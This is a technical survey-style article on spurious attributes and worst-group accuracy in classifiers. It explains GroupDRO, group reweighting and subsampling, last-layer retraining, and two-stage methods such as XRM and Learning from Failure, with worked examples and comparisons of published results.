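# Inferring spurious attributes before group-robust training: XRM and related two-stage methods

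## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious attribute is a property of an input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so at test time. The usual example is the background of a photograph. If nearly every gull in a training set appears in front of the sea, a classifier can label gulls correctly by recognising the sea. This shortcut causes few errors on similar photographs, but the classifier may mislabel a gull photographed in a car park. The bird's shape, which should determine the label, is the core feature.

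Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples, which does not favour the core feature over the spurious attribute. Several training methods recover much of the lost worst-group accuracy, but they require the value of the spurious attribute for every training example, and someone must label these values by hand. A family of two-stage methods infers that information instead. Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) is one such method, and its designers claim that it needs no human annotation of the attribute, even for choosing its settings.

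### Waterbirds

To create the standard test case, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water.

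A group is all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Majority examples have the background that usually goes with their label, and the rest are minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists all four counts. The two right-hand columns of the table below show hypothetical classifiers to illustrate the arithmetic.

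| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy using background only | Accuracy using background and some shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| Average, weighted by share | | | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 60% |

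A classifier that ignores the bird still averages 95%. The more plausible classifier in the last column averages 97.2% but misclassifies two in five waterbirds on land. If it misclassified all of them, its average would drop by only 0.7 percentage points. Real networks behave similarly. The ResNet-50 (a common image network) that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The second figure is the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

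Papers compute average accuracy on Waterbirds in two ways. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, as in the table. The other way is to count correct answers on the balanced test set, which would give the classifier in the last column about 87%, assuming the test set has the same ratio of landbirds to waterbirds as the training set. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues report for ERM and the 84.1% reported in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets.

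*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) also contains an error here. It describes the 73% group as waterbirds on water and the 1% group as landbirds on water, which contradicts the counts above. It appears to swap land and water throughout, so its "landbirds in water" are most likely the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Why the worst group is the thing to measure

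Subpopulation shift is a change in group proportions between training and test. The training distribution is a mixture of group distributions, with weight α_g on group g. The test distribution mixes the same groups with different weights β_g, which are unknown in advance. If the classifier's expected loss on group g is L_g, its expected test loss is the sum of β_g × L_g over all groups. This weighted average is at most the largest L_g, and equals it when all the weight is on that group. So protecting against every possible set of proportions means minimising the loss of the worst group.

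The argument depends on two assumptions that can fail. The groups must be defined by the right attribute, and images within each group must follow the same distribution at test time as in training.

Many papers use environments instead of groups. Environments are subsets of the data across which the core feature keeps the same relation to the label but the spurious attribute does not. In Waterbirds, the majority images can serve as one environment, where water backgrounds indicate waterbirds, and the minority images as another, where they indicate landbirds. Webbed feet indicate waterbirds in both, so a training method that compares the two has a basis for discarding the background. Pezeshki and colleagues treat each combination of environment and label as a group when they train for worst-group accuracy.

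Domain generalisation is a harder problem, in which a model trains on several environments and must perform well on one that was absent from training. In PACS, a benchmark of seven object classes in four visual styles, a model might train on art, cartoons and sketches and then be tested on photographs. Under subpopulation shift, by contrast, every group in the test set has at least a few training examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land.

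### The recurring datasets

Five datasets turn up again and again in work on inferred groups.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
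| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 148,304 | 1,003 |
| ColorMNIST | Digit, in two classes | Colour of the digit | Recoloured from MNIST's 60,000 training digits | Depends on the colouring |

The CivilComments figures come from Yang and colleagues. Other papers use a coarser and larger version of the dataset. The one in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has 238,523 non-toxic comments alone.

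ColorMNIST is the most severe of the five. In the version that Pezeshki and colleagues use, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the digits in one training environment and 90% in the other, but for only 10% at test time. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of the digits in all three, because the dataset's makers deliberately added label noise. Colour is easier to learn than shape and predicts the label better on the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues' ERM model scored 10.0% on its worst group, which is what a classifier using only colour would score.

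### Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance

A low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a classifier relies on a spurious attribute. Yang and colleagues separate the possible causes by treating each input x as a core feature plus an attribute a, and factoring the probability of a label y with Bayes' theorem:

P(y | x) = P(core | y) / P(core) × P(a | y, core) / P(a | core) × P(y)

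The ratio that contains only the core feature stays the same between training and test, so any failure comes from a change in the ratio that contains the attribute or in P(y).

- **Spurious correlation** makes the attribute ratio much larger than one in training but not at test time. Seeing water raises the predicted probability of a waterbird.
- **Attribute imbalance** means that some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training, without any class having more than its share of them. The model is less confident on the rare values.
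- **Class imbalance** is a skew in P(y), which pushes predictions towards the common class whatever the attribute.

They add a fourth case, attribute generalisation, in which a value of the attribute never occurs in training at all.

Most datasets mix these. Yang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the normalised mutual information between attribute and label, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments. The last two are standard benchmarks for spurious correlation but contain hardly any by this measure. Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance (only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word) and CivilComments as having both attribute and class imbalance.

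Gender and hair colour are correlated in CelebA, but gender alone is not enough to predict that someone is blond. By Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond and 2.0% of the men are, so a classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it predicted "not blond" for everyone. In Waterbirds, the best prediction depends on the background, since about 85% of the images with water show a waterbird and under 2% of the images with land do. Blond men are hard to classify in CelebA partly because few men in the dataset are blond and partly because blond people of either gender make up only 14.9% of the data.

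Yang and colleagues tried plain resampling by class, which uses no information about the spurious attribute. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds, which is well within the noise. A group-inference method should therefore have to beat the class-balanced result on CelebA before its gain is attributed to finding gender.

Waterbirds is also the only one of the four image and text benchmarks whose group proportions differ between training and test, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes. On CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, average accuracy under the training proportions already hides poor worst-group accuracy.

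### Why networks learn the attribute first

Neural networks tend to prefer simple predictive features to complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that this bias can be extreme. They counted a feature as simpler if a piecewise linear classifier needs fewer pieces to separate the classes with that feature alone. They trained networks on data they had built with one simple feature and several complex ones, then randomised features to see which ones the networks used. Randomising the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex features had no effect.

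They found the same with images. Each example in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, or a 1 to a picture of a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembling all failed to change this. According to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, the evidence relies on constructed data of this kind because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Their formal treatment covers networks with one hidden layer.

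How simple, or how strong, does a spurious attribute have to be before it wins? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model. Let the label y and the attribute a each be +1 or −1, let them agree with probability α, and let the core feature have strength c and the spurious one strength s. The spurious feature dominates when

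s × (2α − 1) > c

Taking the two inputs to be c·y and s·a shows where this condition comes from. When gradient descent starts from zero weights, each weight initially grows at a rate proportional to the average product of its input and the label. That average is c for the core input and s(2α − 1) for the spurious input, because the average of a·y is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1. The condition compares these two starting rates. With the 95% agreement of Waterbirds, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so a background about 11% stronger than the bird is enough to meet the condition. On synthetic data, the highest loss among minority examples changed as the condition predicts.

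Simplicity bias can also help, since it favours whichever feature dominates, but it does harm when that feature is spurious. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on digit images with an added pixel as the spurious feature. When the pixel was faint, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer optimiser that learns both features at once. As the pixel grew brighter, Muon did better.

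The amount of training data also affects which features a model learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and its errors. In Waterbirds, "judge by the background" is a short rule with 240 exceptions. With more data in the same proportions, the number of exceptions grows until the background rule and its exceptions together take longer to describe than the more complex rule about bird shape. They confirmed the predicted progression from simple to complex features on a semi-synthetic benchmark.

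### Memorising the exceptions

A large network does not leave the 240 exceptions wrong. The accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for ERM on Waterbirds at two points in training show what happens to the worst group:

| | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass over the data | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| After 300 passes | 100% | 60.0% |

After one pass over the training data, the network gets almost every image in its worst group wrong. Class imbalance explains some of this, since waterbirds are under a quarter of the data, but average test accuracy is already 93.8%. By the end of training, the network classifies every training image correctly but still gets 40% of new images from the worst group wrong. This gap is a sign that it has memorised particular minority images, using details that do not carry over to others. It has also learned something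 about birds, or worst-group test accuracy would have stayed near 7%.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trace this to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A network that relies on the background has to memorise only the minority examples, whereas one that relies on shape has to memorise every bird whose shape misleads it. If there are more of those birds than minority examples, relying on the background requires less memorising. Making a network larger can therefore raise its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on minority groups. The effect depends on how far the majority outnumbers the minority and how noisy the spurious attribute's signal is.

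A spurious attribute, even a perfectly labelled one, explains only part of worst-group accuracy. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) shows that a network can do worse on one group than another because that group is harder for it to learn, even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Inferring the groups first

Training methods that use group labels, such as GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, raise worst-group accuracy substantially. But the labels are hard to obtain. Someone would have to know which attribute is spurious, then record it for each of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Pezeshki and colleagues stress the difficulty of knowing which attribute to record, because different models rely on different spurious correlations, and the pattern that misleads a model may be invisible to people. For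 example, a human annotator could easily miss a scanner's imprint on a medical image.

Two-stage methods use the network's own bias to infer the groups. The first stage typically trains a classifier on the ordinary labels under conditions that favour the spurious attribute, such as stopping training early. The classifier then tends to get majority examples right and minority examples wrong, so its errors serve as a guess at which examples are in the minority. The second stage combines this guess with the class labels to form inferred groups, which GroupDRO or another robust method then treats as if a person had supplied them. This approach depends on the first classifier's errors falling mainly on minority examples. If the classifier has begun to recognise the birds, or to memorise them, it will get some minority examples right and others wrong, and the inferred groups will be of little use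 to the second stage.

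## Training with known groups: GroupDRO and group balancing

The second stage of a two-stage method trains a classifier to do well on all groups, using a training set in which every example has a class label and a group. Methods that infer groups frequently use GroupDRO for this step (Jo, Kim and Chae, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025). Others resample the groups or retrain only part of a network. Known-group GroupDRO, which uses human group labels, is the usual standard for judging inferred groups. Papers often call it the oracle, although it is not always the best method even with correct labels.

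### The GroupDRO objective

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss of a network with parameters θ over the training examples in group g. ERM weights each group's loss by the group's share of the training set. GroupDRO ignores these shares and solves

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Lowering the loss of any group except the worst one does not improve this objective.

GroupDRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of possible test distributions. Many earlier versions allow every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues object that such a set can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. GroupDRO allows only mixtures of the training groups, so an equivalent form of the objective is

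min over θ of max over q of the sum of q_g × L_g(θ)

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The network never receives the group as an input, so nobody has to supply group labels at test time.

Jo and colleagues point out that the protection does not extend to changes inside a group. It also fails if the groups do not separate the spurious attribute. In ColorMNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, and therefore in every mixture of them, but not at test time. Pezeshki and colleagues report that GroupDRO with these human-made environments as its groups scored 10.1% on the worst group, no better than ERM.

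### The algorithm, with two updates worked through

Sagawa and colleagues solve the second form by updating q and θ in turn. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, then draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
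4. Move the network's parameters by −η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ, which is an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

With minibatches, the same update can use each group's average loss in the batch. The table below shows two such updates for a majority and a minority group, with invented losses and η_q = 0.5.

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
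| Loss in the first batch | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Multiplier, exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.105 | 2.014 |
| Weight after normalising | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Loss in the second batch | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Multiplier, exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.162 | 1.649 |
| Weight after normalising | 0.279 | 0.721 |

In the first update, applying the multipliers gives weights of 0.553 and 1.007, and dividing by their sum, about 1.56, gives 0.354 and 0.646. The network then takes a gradient step on 0.354 times the majority loss plus 0.646 times the minority loss. Suppose this lowers the minority loss to 1.00 and raises the majority loss to 0.30. The second update multiplies the current weights by 1.162 and 1.649, and normalising gives 0.279 and 0.721. If the minority group made up 5% of the data, ERM would have given it a weight of 0.05 both times.

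The minority group's weight rose in the second update even though its loss had fallen, because that loss was still larger than the majority's. After any number of updates from equal weights, the ratio of the weights is exp(η_q × the difference between the groups' summed losses), which here is exp(0.5 × (2.40 − 0.50)), or about 2.59. Weight keeps moving towards the minority group until its loss drops below the majority's. A step size of 0.5 makes the movement easy to see, but practical values are smaller. For example, Idrissi and colleagues used 0.1 in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

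An earlier GroupDRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable under some settings. They prove that the expected error of their version, which adjusts group weights gradually, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps when the loss is convex. The proof does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. Each pass over the data takes less than 5% longer with their version than with ordinary training.

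### Why regularisation matters

Once a large network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is already near its minimum, so GroupDRO can barely reduce it further. GroupDRO's objective does not measure the gap between training and test accuracy on the minority groups.

Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to prevent a perfect fit. One was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a constant λ times the squared size of the parameters to the loss. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass over each image dataset and three over MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

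| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default regularisation, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The paper describes GroupDRO with default regularisation as no improvement over ERM. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds GroupDRO gained 16.9 points. Perhaps the group weights influence which of the many perfect fits to the training data the network reaches.

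Strong regularisation alone lowers ERM's accuracy on its worst group. The network can no longer fit every training example, and minimising the average loss leaves most of the errors in the small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, while GroupDRO reached 97.5%. Strong regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of GroupDRO's advantage carries over to new images. With early stopping, GroupDRO's average accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ERM's. A stronger penalty did not help the text model on MultiNLI, where the gain came from early stopping.

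Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

min over θ of max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C / √n_g ]

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The added term does not depend on θ, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged, but it affects which group counts as the worst. With C = 2, the term is 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Of these two groups, the waterbirds gain weight until their training loss is about 0.23 lower than the landbirds'. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8%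 on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C to 4 overcorrected, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI with GroupDRO, after searching over penalties, stopping times and values of C. ERM reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% after the same search over penalties and stopping times. For both methods, they chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set.

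In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, they withheld the gender labels and supplied five other attributes instead. Four were distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling, and the fifth was lipstick, which is related to gender. Together with the class label, these made 64 groups. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when given gender and 37.8% for ERM. This result is encouraging for inferred groups because it shows that the groups need not be exact, at least when one of the supplied attributes is a good proxy for the spurious one.

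### Reweighting and subsampling the groups

Group labels also allow a much simpler approach, which is to make the groups equally common in the data the network trains on. Idrissi and colleagues compared two versions.

- **Reweighting groups (RWG)** keeps all the data but changes how often training draws each example, so that every group fills an equal share of the average minibatch. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.
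- **Subsampling groups (SUBG)** cuts every group down to the size of the smallest before training starts. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

Both methods then train with the ordinary average loss. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, worst-group test accuracy averaged 80.5% for GroupDRO, 78.8% for SUBG and 78.4% for RWG.

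GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0%, against 69.6% for RWG and 68.9% for SUBG. On the other three datasets, GroupDRO and RWG both average 81.3%, and SUBG averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because negation words help with only a small part of the data. Subsampling breaks this weak correlation but discards about 96% of the sentence pairs. GroupDRO can instead adjust its weights according to the losses.

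Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, GroupDRO's solution is always a minimiser of the average loss under some set of fixed weights. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the GroupDRO problem, though, and weighting by inverse group size is only a guess at them. For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two data points, GroupDRO's solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a solution with a worst loss of 1.0.

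RWG and GroupDRO depend on regularisation, but SUBG hardly does. The linear case shows why. When the classes are linearly separable, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which is determined by the training points closest to it. RWG draws some points more often but removes none, so the final boundary stays the same, whereas SUBG removes points and can move it. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they considered only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for RWG, 10.3 for GroupDRO and 1.5 for SUBG.

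Stopping RWG early makes it resemble subsampling. Its best run on Waterbirds stopped after three passes. By then, training would have drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times, but only about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying SUBG first, partly because it is faster. A pass took 5 minutes with SUBG, 33 with RWG and 39 with GroupDRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

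In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that most of the network does not need robust training. They trained networks on Waterbirds with ERM and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without any minority images scored 94% on grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% on the usual images. These networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

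They looked for the same effect in images that join an easy digit to a harder picture. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on such images ignored the harder half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new linear classifier could recover the harder half from the network's internal features with high accuracy. When the digit always matched the label, this still worked if the harder half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck.

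Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has two steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM, without using any group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and train a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

The second step is logistic regression, with one setting to tune. The main version takes balanced data from the validation set and averages the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets to form the final layer. Reusing the original training images works less well, probably because the network has already memorised the minority images.

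DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for GroupDRO in the figures Kirichenko and colleagues list. The corresponding figures for DFR and GroupDRO are 88.3% and 88.9% on CelebA, 74.7% and 77.7% on MultiNLI, and 70.1% and 69.9% on CivilComments. DFR comes close to or beats GroupDRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, without any group labels on the training set.

The comparison slightly favours DFR on Waterbirds, because the balanced validation set has an unusually high share of minority images. If waterbirds make up the same share of its 1,199 images as in training, about 140 show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. DFR also raises a problem for inference methods that need a group-labelled validation set to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such a set should train on it.

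### Why the published figures differ

Published scores for known-group GroupDRO on Waterbirds differ. Pezeshki and colleagues report 86.5%, averaged over ten runs. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 90.7% in a table that compares its tree-shaped classifier with eight other methods. The table below collects the published worst-group accuracies, in per cent. The CivilComments scores are only roughly comparable, because papers use different versions of that dataset.

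| Method | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | – |
| GroupDRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| GroupDRO | Pezeshki and colleagues | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| GroupDRO | Garg and colleagues (copied) | 90.7 | 89.3 | – | – |
| RWG | Sagawa and colleagues | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 | – |
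| RWG | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| RWG | Pezeshki and colleagues | 87.3 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| SUBG | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| SUBG | Pezeshki and colleagues | 87.1 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 71.1 |
| DFR | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR | Garg and colleagues (copied) | 92.1 | 86.9 | – | – |

Tuning probably explains much of the spread in GroupDRO's Waterbirds scores. Sagawa and colleagues got 84.6% and 86.0% without the group-size adjustment, and 90.5% and 91.4% when they used it or searched over it. Idrissi and colleagues do not list the adjustment constant, C, among the settings they tuned, and their 87.1% is close to the unadjusted results. RWG does not have this adjustment, and its three scores differ by only 0.7 points.

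Results also vary by chance between training runs. The standard deviation across Idrissi and colleagues' five runs of GroupDRO on Waterbirds was 3.4 points. Sagawa and colleagues report an error of 1.1 points for their 91.4%, but this reflects only the limited number of test images, not variation between runs.

Some figures also differ from those in the papers they are credited to. Garg and colleagues did not run GroupDRO. They report 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA and credit both figures to Sagawa and colleagues, whose table has 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The DFR figures that Garg and colleagues credit to Kirichenko and colleagues also differ from those in the original table.

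The ERM baseline varies even more. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7% according to Sagawa and colleagues, 66.4% according to Pezeshki and colleagues, and 85.5% according to Idrissi and colleagues. GroupDRO's gain over ERM is therefore 27.7, 20.1 and 1.6 points, respectively. The hyperparameter search by Idrissi and colleagues included much smaller batches than the 128 images Sagawa and colleagues used.

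A claim to match GroupDRO with known groups is hard to interpret without the baseline figure, because reported baselines on Waterbirds differ by almost five points. GroupDRO trained on XRM's groups scores 88.1%, which is higher than the 86.5% for known groups in the same paper but lower than the 90.7% and 91.4% reported in other papers. It is safer to compare figures from the same set of experiments.

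### GroupDRO and DFR in 2026

In Garg and colleagues' other benchmarks, training with known groups seems to help most where ERM fails badly. In their five-class coloured version of MNIST, colour matches the class for 99.5% of the training digits. Worst-group accuracy is 0.0% for ERM and 78.5% for GroupDRO. In a version that instead removes most of the eights from training, worst-group accuracy is 93.9% for ERM, 96.8% for GroupDRO and 97.1% for DFR.

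On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mainly beside benign lesions, group labels make almost no difference. Garg and colleagues measure the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On lesions without patches, this area is 0.923 for GroupDRO and 0.922 for both DFR and ERM. The GroupDRO figures on all these datasets come from earlier papers, but Garg and colleagues ran DFR themselves on ISIC and the version of MNIST with few eights.

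Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented GroupDRO and DFR for a harder setting, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than GroupDRO and DFR. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the spurious correlation. To make the comparison fair, they applied GroupDRO to a network that was already biased. Most two-stage pipelines instead use GroupDRO to train the final classifier from the start, so the result is weaker evidence about those pipelines.

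They could not choose settings reliably with so few minority examples in the validation set, and this problem applies more widely. Sagawa and colleagues had anticipated it when they balanced the Waterbirds validation set, and warned that tuning on a skewed one would probably be noisier. If the validation set had matched the training set's proportions, its 1,199 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, and one more mistake among them would have lowered that group's accuracy by 7 points.

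## Inferring groups from a first classifier's errors and features

GroupDRO and the balancing methods need a group label for every training example. Papers from 2020 and 2021 inferred these labels from an ordinary classifier, whose errors identify the minority examples if it relies on the spurious attribute.

### Networks fit the majority examples first

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested when a correlated attribute does harm. They coloured MNIST digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour assigned to their digit, then tested on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to predict the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to predict the colour scored 99.97%, almost the same as without the correlation. The correlation harmed only the digit classifier, because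 colour is easier to learn than shape.

The order of learning also differed. When the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the core feature, the loss on majority examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on minority examples rose at first and fell only later. When the spurious attribute was harder to learn, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. So for a period early in training, a high loss marks a minority example, but only if the spurious attribute is the easier one to learn.

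### How many of the errors are minority examples?

Garg and colleagues derive the share of minority examples among a classifier's errors when there are two classes and the spurious attribute has two values. They assume that the attribute agrees with the label in a proportion ρ of examples and that the classifier follows the attribute with probability 1 − ε.

- In a majority example, the attribute points to the correct label, so the classifier errs with probability ε. Majority errors make up ερ of the data.
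- In a minority example, the attribute points to the wrong label, so the classifier errs with probability 1 − ε. Minority errors make up (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the data.

Dividing the minority errors by all errors gives

share of minority examples among the errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, ρ is 0.95. With ε = 0.02, minority errors are 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 of the data and majority errors are 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, so minority examples make up 0.049 / 0.068, or about 72%, of the errors. The table applies the formula to the 240 minority and 4,555 majority images in the training set.

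| ε | Minority images among the errors | Majority images among the errors | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 235 | 91 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 216 | 456 | 32% |
| 0.20 | 192 | 911 | 17% |

The share falls quickly because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority. Each extra percentage point of ε adds about 46 majority images to the errors and removes about two minority images. Majority and minority images are equally common among the errors when ε equals 1 − ρ, so the stronger the spurious correlation, the less the first classifier can depart from it before most of its errors are majority images.

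Garg and colleagues' assumption about simplicity bias is that, over the whole dataset, the predictions match the spurious attribute with probability 1 − ε. The derivation also needs this probability to be the same for majority and minority examples. For example, the predictions of a classifier that gets every training label right match the background in 95% of the Waterbirds images, because the labels do, so ε is 0.05 under the stated assumption. The formula then gives minority examples a 50% share of the classifier's errors, but it makes none. The formula therefore describes a classifier that has learned the spurious attribute and little else, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to obtain such a classifier or manage without one.

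### Learning from Failure: making the first network more biased

Learning from Failure (LfF), the method that Nam and colleagues built on their findings, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the spurious attribute, and its failures determine the weights for training the second. To strengthen the first network's bias, they replace the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, with generalised cross-entropy:

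GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which shrinks the influence of examples the network gets wrong.

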